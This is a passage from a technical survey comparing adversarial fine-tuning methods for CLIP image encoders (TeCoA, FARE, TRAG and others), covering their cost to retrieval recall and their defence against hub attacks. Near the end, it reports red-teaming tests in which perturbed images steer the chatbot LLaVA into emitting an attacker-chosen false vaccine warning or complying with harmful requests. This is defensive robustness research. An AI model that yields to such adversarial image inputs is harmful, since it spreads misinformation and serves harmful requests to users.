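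The original TeCoA recipe used two PGD steps at a radius of 1/255 and ran for 10 epochs (passes through the training set). Schlarmann and colleagues later retrained TeCoA using AdamW instead of SGD, with ten PGD steps and two epochs, so the total was still 20 attack steps per image. On a ViT-B/32 encoder, clean accuracy on ImageNet classification rose from 54.6% to 70.3%. On 13 other classification datasets, clean accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.1%, and robust accuracy at 1/255 stayed at 38.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the newer settings for its comparisons, so "TeCoA" in a recent paper may not mean the 2022 recipe.

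### What 1,000 class names leave out

The small gain on other datasets points to a weakness in TeCoA's loss, which depends only on the image's similarities to the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Suppose a photograph labelled "golden retriever" shows the dog asleep in the snow. If training moves the image's embedding so that all 1,000 similarities all rise or all fall by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, but the image may now match "a dog runs through the snow" better than "a dog sleeps in the snow".

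Adversarial training also tends to remove detail. If PGD can use a visual detail to make the encoder confuse two class names, weakening the encoder's response to that detail lowers the loss, which has no term for how useful the detail is for matching other texts. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's lower accuracy on unattacked images from other classification datasets to training with a fixed list of class names. Retrieval should suffer at least as much, since captions differ in actions, colors, positions and numbers of things, and few of these appear in a list of object names.

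TeCoA's loss also doesn't constrain the length of φ(x), the encoder's raw output before the system scales it to length 1. The loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, so multiplying φ(x) by 3 for one image and by 0.5 for another would not change it. This harms systems such as LLaVA, a chatbot that passes CLIP's unscaled outputs to a language model. Length doesn't affect a search system that ranks by cosine similarity, so the problem for retrieval is that TeCoA changes the embedding's direction.

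### FARE: holding the embedding in place

FARE drops the class names. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains the new encoder φ to give an attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\;\big\lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\rVert^2$$

For each training image x, the frozen copy first computes the target φ₀(x). PGD then perturbs the image to push the new encoder's output as far from the target as it can, and the weight update pulls the output back toward the target. PGD has to start from a random point within the radius because the two encoders are initially identical, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. Training needs neither labels nor the text encoder, so any collection of images would work. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA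 fair.

FARE's loss also covers clean images, because δ = 0 is one of the permitted perturbations. If the worst squared distance for an image is L, its clean embedding has moved by at most √L from the original, and the embeddings of any two perturbed versions are at most 2√L apart. These limits hold for any attack goal, such as moving the image away from its captions, toward a chosen text or toward the middle of all queries, because FARE penalizes movement of the embedding equally in every direction. TeCoA penalizes only movements that change the ranking of ImageNet's class names or the gaps between their similarity scores.

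FARE trains for two epochs on ImageNet, using ten PGD steps of 1/255 each and a radius of either 2/255 or 4/255. With 1.28 million images and eleven passes per image in each epoch, this takes about 28 million passes through the encoder. CLIP's original training processed 12.8 billion image-text pairs (32 epochs over 400 million pairs), so FARE needs about 0.2% of that computation.

Even when trained without labels, the encoder can fit ImageNet too closely. In trials with a ViT-B/32 at 4/255, a learning rate ten times larger improved robust accuracy on ImageNet but lowered average clean accuracy on the other classification datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the smaller rate. Replacing the squared distance with a sum of absolute differences mattered much less, changing the averages by 0.2 points or less.

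Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far the embeddings had moved from the original clean embedding, as an average squared distance over 500 ImageNet test images with a ViT-L/14 encoder. These distances are not retrieval or classification scores.

| Encoder | Clean image | Image attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
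| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

Fine-tuning itself causes most of the shift in TeCoA's embeddings, and the attack adds comparatively little. Training FARE with a larger radius shifts clean embeddings further but reduces how far an attack shifts them, so a site has to choose between preserving clean embeddings and resisting attacks. Both effects carry over to accuracy, and FARE keeps more of CLIP's clean zero-shot classification accuracy than TeCoA.

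### How far can a similarity change?

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small movement of the image embedding implies a small change in its similarity to any text. For every image x and text t,

$$\big|s_{\text{new}}(x,t)-s_{\text{old}}(x,t)\big| \;\le\; \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert},\frac{2}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}\right)\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert$$

In the proof, both similarities are dot products with the same text vector of length 1, so they differ by at most the distance between the two scaled image vectors. That distance is at most the sum of two parts, one from the movement itself and one from the difference in length. The difference in length can't exceed the movement, so each part is at most the movement divided by the length, and adding them gives the factor of 2.

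With embeddings of length 10 and a movement of 0.5, the bound is 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1. No caption's similarity to the image can change by more than that, even if the caption wasn't considered during training. The bound is loose, because a movement of 0.5 can turn a vector of length 10 by only about 0.05 radians, which limits the change in similarity to about 0.05.

Whether 0.1 is small depends on the gaps between competing items. In Zhang and colleagues' retrieval measurements with ImageBind on COCO, an image had an average similarity of 0.311 to its own captions and 0.014 to random ones. A change of 0.1 would not close that gap. But the captions most likely to outrank the right one describe similar scenes, and there the gap is probably a few hundredths. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 already makes the right caption 148 times as probable as a given rival, so widening it further would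 have barely reduced CLIP's training loss. A change within the guaranteed limit of 0.1 could therefore still put a wrong caption first.

The guarantee is even weaker in text-to-image search, which compares different images whose similarity scores can change independently. The right image's score may fall by 0.1 while a wrong image's rises by 0.1, so the right image is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its original score is more than 0.2 higher.

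In practice, embeddings move much more than 0.5. For FARE at 2/255, the average squared distance is 32.7, which corresponds to a movement of about 5.7. An embedding would then need a length of about 114 for the theorem to guarantee a change of at most 0.1.

In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) scaled old and new embeddings to length 1, so the distances between them depend only on direction. They used a ViT-B/32 encoder and images from 15 classification datasets. On clean images, the average squared distance was 0.161 for FARE and 0.444 for TeCoA, which correspond to average cosine similarities of 0.92 and 0.78 between an image's old and new embeddings. TeCoA therefore changes the direction of embeddings far more than FARE does, and the large distances in the table above are not just harmless changes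 of length.

A squared distance of 0.161 means the embedding moved by about 0.40. Moving directly toward one caption would change that caption's similarity by 0.40, which is more than the gap between an average matching pair and a random pair. Moving in a random direction in the encoder's 512 dimensions would typically change a similarity by only about 0.02. The actual change is presumably between these two values. The theorem explains why limiting the embedding's movement preserves the rankings, but FARE's measured movements are too large for the theorem to guarantee this, so only retrieval tests can show how much recall remains.

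The same geometry gives the minimum distance an attacker must move an image's embedding to make the image a hub. In the ImageBind measurements, a hub needed an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions, while a random image had 0.014. The mean caption embedding had a length of 0.454, so moving an image embedding of length 1 can raise its average similarity by at most 0.454 times the distance moved. The attacker must therefore move it by at least 0.378 / 0.454, or about 0.83. Cui and colleagues' figure for FARE on attacked images, 0.194, corresponds to a movement of 0.44. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from a different encoder and a test of class labels at a small radius, not from a hub attack at 16/255.

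### Adding the original model's predictions

Most of FARE's successors use class labels again. They keep TeCoA's loss, or a close variant, and add a term to limit the damage that fine-tuning does to CLIP.

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced PMG-AFT, which adds a loss term based on the original model's predictions. During training, the frozen original encoder and the new encoder each receive the attacked image and produce probabilities for the class names. The added term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. Another, smaller term compares the new encoder's probabilities for the attacked image with its probabilities for the clean one.

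Wang and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and tested classification on it and 15 other datasets at a radius of 1/255. TeCoA alone averaged 47.0% clean accuracy and 27.0% robust accuracy. Matching the original model's predictions raised these to 58.3% and 28.4%, so that term mainly restores clean accuracy. The companion term raised robust accuracy to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The robust figures overstate robustness, since undefended CLIP scored 17.4% against the same ten-step attack but only 1.7% against AutoAttack.

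AGFT, which Cui, Guan and two colleagues presented in June 2026, removes the correct label from the loss. It trains the encoder to match the original model's probabilities instead, after a higher temperature spreads them more evenly. An image of a golden retriever then also trains the encoder to keep some similarity to "Labrador retriever", whereas a single correct label would treat "Labrador retriever" and "volcano" as equally wrong.

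### Attention maps, margins and spread-out names

A Vision Transformer produces a vector for each patch of the image before it forms the final embedding. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) multiply each of these vectors by the text embedding of the image's class. This gives a map of which parts of the image match the class name. An attack often shifts the highlighted area from the object to the background. Their method, TGA-ZSR, penalizes the new encoder when its map of either the attacked or the clean image differs from the original encoder's map of the clean image.

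In their classification tests at 1/255, after training on TinyImageNet, the ordinary cross-entropy loss gave 45.0% clean and 29.5% robust accuracy. Adding the term for attacked images gave 50.0% and 31.7%, and adding the term for clean images gave 56.5% and 42.0%. Most of the benefit came from keeping the maps of clean images stable. The text also matters, since maps from Grad-CAM, which doesn't multiply by a text embedding, gave 45.0% and 29.5%, the same as without any map.

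TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy of 42.0% was almost ten points above PMG-AFT's, but that lead disappeared against AutoAttack, where TGA-ZSR scored 30.9% and PMG-AFT 30.8%. Yu and colleagues used a much smaller weight on the clean-image term for the AutoAttack experiment, so the 42.0% and 30.9% come from different encoders. When Cui and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet at 2/255, TGA-ZSR had lower robust accuracy than PMG-AFT, at 29.3% compared with 32.0%.

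*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* changes the class names' embeddings instead. It introduces LAAT, which uses them as fixed anchors for the image encoder. Ordinary class texts lie too close together for this to work well, so LAAT first spreads them apart and adjusts the cross-entropy loss to match. Wider spacing lets an image embedding move further before its label changes. If the embedding starts exactly on its anchor, the label changes halfway to the next one. Two anchors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, so the embedding can move 0.22. At a similarity of 0.5, they are 1.0 apart and it can move 0.5.

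However, spreading the names apart looks like a problem for search. Users' queries still go through the text encoder, and an image encoder trained toward displaced anchors may no longer align with the query embeddings unless the system displaces every query in the same way.

*TIMA* (2024) uses the margin between classes. For an attacked image, it takes the similarity to the closest wrong class name and subtracts the similarity to the right one. If these are 0.24 and 0.27, the result is −0.03. A positive result means that the attack has succeeded. In a search, the same difference, calculated with captions, determines whether the right caption ranks first. But the wrong answers in TIMA's training are class names, not captions of similar scenes.

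### TRAG: which movements change the meaning

FARE penalizes movement of the embedding equally in every direction, although some directions hardly affect any caption. Matching predictions, as PMG-AFT and AGFT do, protects too few directions. Cui and colleagues show that for small movements the KL divergence is a sum over pairs of class names. Each pair penalizes movement along the line between its two text embeddings, with a weight proportional to the product of their probabilities. Suppose the original model gives "golden retriever" a probability of 0.9, "Labrador retriever" 0.09 and "volcano" 0.001. The product is 0.081 for the two dogs and 0.0009 for the golden retriever and the volcano, so the second pair's weight is 90 times smaller. Directions that separate the image from improbable names, or from texts that aren't on the list of class names, therefore have little or no protection.

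Cui and colleagues' method, TRAG (textual response-aware guidance), uses the text encoder to find its directions in the shared image-text space. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, it calculates how the text embedding would move if the vectors for the name's words changed slightly in any direction. Such changes move the embedding a lot along some directions and barely along others. Cui and colleagues treat the directions with large movements as those in which meaning varies, including the meanings of texts other than the class names.

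TRAG then adds a penalty to TeCoA's loss. If d is the movement of the scaled image embedding away from its original clean position, the penalty is

$$\lambda\; d^{\top} M_x\, d$$

The matrix M_x assigns a weight to each direction. It is an average of the class names' response patterns, in which the names most similar to the clean image count most. The weights always add up to the number of dimensions, so raising one lowers others. For example, with two dimensions and responses of 4 and 1, the weights would be 1.6 and 0.4. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty for a movement of 0.1 would then be 0.016 in the sensitive direction and 0.004 in the other, compared with 0.01 in each under equal weights.

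If a budget limits the total penalty, the damage that a movement can do in one direction is the squared response divided by the weight. Cui and colleagues minimize the sum of this damage over all directions, which makes the weights proportional to the size of the responses rather than to their squares. In the same example, where the responses are 4 and 1, weights of 1.6 and 0.4 give a sum of 16/1.6 + 1/0.4 = 12.5. Equal weights give 17, and so do weights proportional to the squares.

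Cui and colleagues compared the kinds of guidance in the same training setup, with a ViT-B/32 encoder at 2/255 and 16 classification datasets. Weighting all directions equally gave 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy, matching predictions gave 54.8% and 34.9%, and TRAG gave 59.6% and 35.1%. When they assigned the response patterns to the wrong class names, accuracy was still 58.8% and 34.8%, so matching each pattern to the right name adds less than a point. TRAG also did well with the ten class names of CIFAR-10 as its only anchors, which suggests that the text encoder responds in similar directions for many different words.

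Cui and colleagues describe four other recent methods. One method from 2025 aligns regions along the path of an attack, and another from that year aligns subspaces of image and text embeddings. The other two, QT-AFT and AdvFLYP, train on captions.

Retrieval depends on how much of the original embedding each method preserves, including the parts that class labels don't test. Cui and colleagues measured this on their 15 classification datasets after training at 2/255. Movement is the average squared distance between scaled embeddings. Change in predictions is the KL divergence between the original model's class probabilities for the clean image and the new model's. Lower is better in every column.

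| Method | Movement, clean | Movement, attacked | Change in predictions, clean | Change in predictions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.161 | 0.194 | 0.433 | 1.187 |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 0.271 | 0.453 | 0.995 |
| PMG-AFT | 0.354 | 0.381 | 0.662 | 1.183 |
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 0.476 | 0.866 | 1.503 |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 0.613 | 1.167 | 1.500 |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.886 | 1.592 |

TRAG lets image embeddings move further than FARE does, but its predictions change less under attack, as one would expect if it restricts movement in the directions that affect predictions. On clean images, FARE is still slightly better by both measures. AGFT and TGA-ZSR move the embeddings further than TeCoA, although both use the original model as a guide. Part of AGFT's change in predictions may reflect its deliberately softened targets. Under attack, AGFT nevertheless kept 45.0% of the original model's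 correct class predictions, against 39.7% for FARE and 34.5% for TeCoA. An encoder can therefore classify well even after most of its embeddings have moved far, so a high classification score is weak evidence that it has preserved its caption rankings.

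## What do TeCoA and FARE cost in retrieval, and what do they protect?

The fullest comparison of TeCoA and FARE is a test of zero-shot classification. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, a large Vision Transformer, with each method at a radius of 2/255 and again at 4/255. They tested the resulting encoders on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, attacking 1,000 images from each dataset with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack, at 100 steps each. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent.

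| ViT-L/14 encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
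| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA outperforms FARE on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels. On the other 13 datasets, training at 2/255 lowers average clean accuracy by 13.1 points for TeCoA and 6.1 for FARE, while their robust accuracy at that radius is nearly the same. FARE trained at 4/255 scores higher than TeCoA trained at 2/255 on all three averages.

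Smaller encoders show the same gap between FARE and TeCoA. On a ViT-B/32 trained at 1/255, clean accuracy on the 13 datasets was 60.5% for FARE and 53.1% for the retrained TeCoA, compared with 64.1% for the original encoder. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports averages of 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA over 16 datasets.

Accuracy drops most when class names differ in small details or when the images look unlike ImageNet's photographs. On STL-10, which has ten classes of everyday things, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5% with FARE at 2/255 and by about three points with TeCoA. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are makes and models, it fell from 77.9% to 70.5% with FARE and to 50.1% with TeCoA. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to about 26% with both.

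PCAM, a dataset of tissue scans in two classes, also inflates the robust averages. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean scans and 50.2% on attacked ones. A classifier that gave every scan the same label would do as well, and no attack could lower its score. Without PCAM, FARE's lead over TeCoA at 4/255 shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.1. Retrieval scores can't be inflated this way, because an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have almost no recall even on clean images.

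### Clean recall on COCO

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured the clean recall of FARE encoders in text-to-image search on COCO. Their main subject is LEAF, which makes CLIP's text encoder robust to small spelling changes. LEAF applies FARE's idea to text by training the text encoder to give a misspelled sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the correct one. They combined these text encoders with FARE image encoders trained at 2/255 and compared each pair with the original CLIP model of the same size. ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 are larger than ViT-L/14 and come from OpenCLIP.

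| Model | R@1, original | R@1, robust pair | R@5, original | R@5, robust pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 49.11 | 48.71 | 73.79 | 73.71 |
| ViT-H/14 | 58.64 | 56.80 | 81.29 | 80.65 |
| ViT-g/14 | 60.64 | 55.98 | 82.22 | 79.33 |

The ViT-L/14 pair lost 0.40 points at R@1. On the COCO test set, which has 25,000 captions, that would mean 100 fewer captions for which the right image ranks first. The ViT-H/14 pair lost 1.84 points, which would be 460 captions, and the ViT-g/14 pair lost 4.66 points, which would be 1,165. These are net losses, since the right image probably moved up to first for some captions.

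The smallest loss, 0.4 points, may be chance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used 1,000 captions in the attack experiment reported alongside these figures, and in a sample of that size 0.4 points is four captions. Their recall is also higher than the 48.5% that Zhang and colleagues measured for an OpenCLIP ViT with all 5,000 test images in the gallery. This may be because the encoders differ in size or because the gallery was smaller. If the gallery was smaller, the loss on the full test set could be larger.

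The robust pairs differ from the originals in both encoders, so the loss can't be attributed to the image encoder alone. In their classification tests, Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced one encoder at a time. On ImageNet with ViT-L/14, clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.7% when they replaced only the image encoder, and to 73.4% when they replaced only the text encoder. With ViT-g/14, replacing the image encoder lowered accuracy more (77.8% to 73.8%, compared with 76.3% for the text encoder). They suspect the ViT-g/14 image encoder was worse because it was trained on batches of 64 images instead of 128. In retrieval, training the text encoder against stronger attacks slightly lowered clean recall, so the text encoder probably accounts for part of the loss there too.

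A site can more than make up for these losses by choosing a larger model. The robust ViT-H/14 pair ranks the right image first for 56.80% of captions, 7.7 points more than the undefended ViT-L/14. It also beats the robust ViT-g/14 pair.

This experiment did not include TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues tested both on classification and inside chatbots but not on retrieval. The missing recall figures can't be estimated from their losses in classification accuracy, because one loss doesn't predict the other even among the encoders measured on both.

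### Why classification is a poor guide to recall

There is good reason to expect recall to fall more than classification accuracy. *CyCLIP* (2022), a paper on a variant of CLIP training, attributes CLIP's modest recall on COCO and Flickr30K to the need to match captions to images at several levels of detail, whereas classification usually requires matching one object to a simple text.

A caption search also involves more close rivals. Suppose that fine-tuning adds small errors to the similarities, and that each close rival overtakes the right answer with a probability of 1%. With two close rivals, the right answer stays first 98% of the time. With 50, it does so only 61% of the time. If the probability doubles to 2%, the figures become 96% and 36%. The same damage to the embeddings costs two points in the easy test and about 24 in the hard one. (This treats the rivals' errors as independent.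 Real errors are partly shared, which makes the difference smaller.)

The measurements for FARE don't bear this out consistently:

| Robust pair | Points lost, ImageNet classification | Points lost, average of 13 classification datasets | Points lost, COCO R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 4.7 |

The ViT-H/14 pair shows the smallest loss of accuracy on ImageNet, and the ViT-L/14 pair shows a loss nearly ten times as large. The order is reversed for retrieval. For all three models, the 13-dataset average falls by more than recall does.

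The choice of images probably explains much of this. In the ViT-L/14 pair, accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 63.4% to 28.7%, which alone accounts for half of the average loss, while accuracy on STL-10 fell by only 0.7 points. FARE learned to reproduce the original embeddings on ImageNet photographs, and COCO's pictures of streets, kitchens and animals resemble those far more than satellite images do. A photo site can therefore expect a loss nearer to the COCO figures. An archive of satellite images or medical scans could lose a great deal of recall, and should measure it on its own gallery before switching encoders.

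TeCoA may well fit the argument better, because it moves clean embeddings much further than FARE does. Image captioning gives some indirect evidence. Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA, a chatbot that reads images through CLIP, and had it caption COCO and Flickr30K images. The scores below are CIDEr scores, not recall figures, and measure how closely a generated caption matches human-written ones.

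| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | Flickr30K, clean | Flickr30K, 2/255 | Flickr30K, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 57.1 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 48.6 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
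| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 61.6 | 31.4 | 22.8 |

On clean Flickr30K images, FARE at 2/255 lowered the original score by 8%, and TeCoA lowered it by 26%. For one photograph, LLaVA with the original CLIP described a gloved person holding a vial of liquid. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, LLaVA called the vial "a blue object", and with FARE it called it a box. A search for "vial" would depend on this detail.

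However, captioning results probably exaggerate TeCoA's disadvantage. LLaVA uses the encoder's unscaled output vectors for every image patch, so changes in their length make its captions worse but don't affect retrieval.

### Attacks on labels and attacks on captions

The robust classification figures come from attacks that push an image away from its class name. An attacker who wants to spoil a search pushes it away from its captions instead. These directions differ, and each attack has less effect on the text it doesn't target. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports measurements on 10,000 ImageNet images with generated captions. Before any attack, the average image had a CLIP similarity of 0.285 to its class name and 0.313 to its caption. Attacking the class name lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, respectively, while attacking the caption lowered them to 0.199 and 0.100.

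An encoder can therefore resist attacks on class names and still be weak against attacks on captions. FARE trains against images that PGD has pushed away from their original embedding in any direction. In the same measurements, that kind of attack lowered both similarities about equally, to 0.170 and 0.157. This is a reason to expect FARE to do better than TeCoA against attacks on captions.

LLaVA's scores under attack weakly support this, since that attack targeted captions. Among the encoders trained at 2/255, TeCoA led FARE by 6.5 points in the classification test at 4/255, but FARE was slightly ahead in COCO captioning at the same radius. Part of this reversal comes from FARE's higher clean captioning score. FARE kept 28% of its clean score under attack, and TeCoA kept 31%.

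Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked retrieval by changing one or two characters of a text query, without creating new English words, so that its embedding moved toward that of an unrelated sentence. With two changed characters, R@1 fell from 49.11% to 30.66% on the original ViT-L/14 and from 48.71% to 40.22% when both the image and text encoders were robust. The robust text encoder almost certainly explains the smaller drop. In a news classification test with one changed character, accuracy was 44.7% for the original CLIP, 44.5% with only a robust image encoder, and 60.1% with only a robust text encoder.

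This experiment measures how much FARE reduces retrieval recall on clean images, but not its recall on perturbed images. It also leaves out attacks like Co-Attack that change image and text together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and name joint attacks as a possible weakness they did not study.

### From 4/255 to 16/255

TeCoA and FARE encoders are usually trained at a radius of 4/255 or less, while Zhang and colleagues ran their main hub attack at 16/255, which is at least four times as large. The table shows how quickly protection fades beyond the training radius, measured by average classification accuracy on the 13 datasets, in percent.

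| Encoder | Training radius | Clean | At the training radius | At twice the radius | At four times the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 1/255 | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 1/255 | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 2.9 |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | not tested |
| ViT-L/14, FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | not tested |

FARE loses robustness faster than TeCoA as the attack radius grows, and it has almost none left at four times its training radius. If an encoder trained at 4/255 behaved the same way, an attacker with a budget of 16/255 could break nearly any image-text match. Robustness need not depend only on the ratio of the two radii, but the table gives no reason to expect a better result.

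But making a hub is harder than breaking a match, because the attacker has to move the embedding to a particular place. Robust encoders have resisted such targeted attacks much better than untargeted ones. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a false warning about vaccines, using 10,000 attack steps per image. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 images with the original CLIP, on five with TeCoA trained at 2/255 and on three with FARE trained at 2/255. It never succeeded against the encoders trained at 4/255. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 thus blocked 98% of the targeted attacks, although it kept only 20.5% classification accuracy under untargeted attack at the same radius.

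Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaking, where a perturbed image is meant to make the chatbot LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With an unperturbed image, LLaVA complied with 12 to 14 of the 40 requests, depending on the encoder. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, the count rose to 24 for the original CLIP but only to 15 for FARE trained at 4/255, and it stayed at 14 for TeCoA. At 64/255, it was 36 for the original and 23 for each robust encoder. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since better jailbreaking attacks may exist.

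A hub is easier to create than an attack that must produce an exact sentence, because it only has to match the average query a little better than the right images do. FARE also doesn't move the attacker's target, the mean of the query embeddings, because it leaves the text encoder unchanged. It is trained to keep clean images in their old positions, so the gap between images and captions remains. But it can limit how far a perturbation moves an image into that gap.

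Zhang and colleagues built hubs only against encoders without adversarial training, so their results don't show how much a FARE or TeCoA encoder would reduce the hubs' effect. A useful test would be to build hubs directly against a robust ViT-L/14, at radii from 2/255 to 16/255, and report how many of the 25,000 COCO captions each hub ranks first for. The test would also need results for the undefended encoder below 8/255, the smallest radius Zhang and colleagues used. Otherwise, a hub's failure at 4/255 might be due to the small radius and not the defense.

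Robust encoders should at least stop hubs an attacker made for ordinary CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on COCO images perturbed at 4/255 against the version with the original CLIP encoder. The captioning score was 3.1 with that encoder and 115.5 with FARE trained at 2/255, which is as good as on clean images. But this is a transfer attack, and the protection lasts only until the attacker finds out which encoder the site uses. Both research groups have published their robust encoders, so an attacker can download them and run PGD on them directly.

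### The objection that adversarial training doesn't suit retrieval

Zhang and colleagues doubt that adversarial training can protect search systems. They argue that it scales poorly, that researchers have shown its benefits mostly on toy datasets such as CIFAR-10, and that retrieval uses much larger models and realistic images. They also argue that a search system must respond to small differences between images to tell them apart, and that an attacker can exploit this sensitivity. This makes it hard to specify which images a robust encoder should treat as alike.

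The argument about scale is weaker now that robust training doesn't require training a whole model from scratch. FARE fine-tunes an existing encoder on ImageNet photographs at CLIP's normal resolution, using about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended it to ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 with eight GPUs. Under attack at 2/255, the three robust pairs averaged between 41.3% and 45.9% on the 13 classification datasets, where the originals scored about zero, so the method didn't weaken as the models grew. Because computation was still limited, the researchers halved the number of training steps for the two larger encoders and left out OpenCLIP's largest, ViT-bigG.

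The objection about sensitivity rests on confusing small differences in meaning with small differences in pixel values. Two photographs can differ slightly in meaning, say a dog asleep and a dog lying awake, and still have pixels that differ by 100 levels or more. A robust encoder must give nearly the same embedding to all versions of an image within the radius ε. This prevents it from telling two images apart only if some perturbed version could belong to both, which requires every pixel value of the two images to lie within 2ε of each other, or 8 levels when ε is 4/255. Photographs of different scenes practically never come that close, so a perfect encoder could be robust and still tell them apart. FARE also avoids having to specify which images belong together, because its training target for each attacked image is the embedding of that image's clean original.

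Real training falls short of that perfect encoder, so the objection still partly holds. Raising FARE's training radius from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered clean classification accuracy on the 13 datasets from 67.0% to 61.1%. Matching the hub attack by training at 16/255 would mean doubling the radius twice more. At that radius, two pictures whose pixels differ by up to 32 levels could both be altered versions of the same image. That difference is enough to hide faint lettering or a pale bird against the sky, which some users search for.

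## Does adversarial training on captions serve retrieval better?

TeCoA trains on class names and FARE on images alone, but people search with sentences. CLIP learned to match sentences from captioned images, so researchers have tried adversarial fine-tuning on captions as well. The usual loss keeps TeCoA's form but replaces the 1,000 class names with the N captions in the current training batch. For an attacked image z_i with caption t_i, it is

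$$L_{\text{cap}}(z_i) = -\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Confusing "a dog sleeps in the snow" with "a dog runs through the snow" now raises the loss, but only if both captions are in the same batch. Small random batches seldom contain two captions this similar. In a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs, an image has only about a 12% chance of sharing its class with another, so the encoder can usually find the right caption from the object alone.

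### Fine-tuning on web captions

Cui and colleagues compared several methods by using each to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. They then tested retrieval on COCO and Flickr30K without training on either.

CC3M has no class labels, so TeCoA's loss presumably takes the form above in this test. FARE ignores the captions. QT-AFT, the method proposed in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adds the caption loss to FARE's:

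$$L_{\text{QT-AFT}} = \lVert \phi(z_i)-\phi_0(x_i)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, L_{\text{cap}}(z_i)$$

In the original experiments, λ was 10. AdvFLYP, designed for web image-text pairs, adds two penalties to a contrastive caption loss: one on movement of the embedding, as in FARE, and one on changes from the original model's predictions, as in PMG-AFT. TRAG adds its direction-weighted penalty to the caption loss, but the directions still come from the 1,000 ImageNet class names.

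The table gives R@1 on COCO in percent. "Attacked" means PGD on the images at 2/255.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Image-to-text, clean | Image-to-text, attacked | Text-to-image, clean | Text-to-image, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.2 | 0.1 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 41.3 | 21.9 | 28.0 | 15.1 |
| FARE | 45.0 | 25.7 | 31.3 | 17.4 |
| AdvFLYP | 44.6 | 27.4 | 31.5 | 19.2 |
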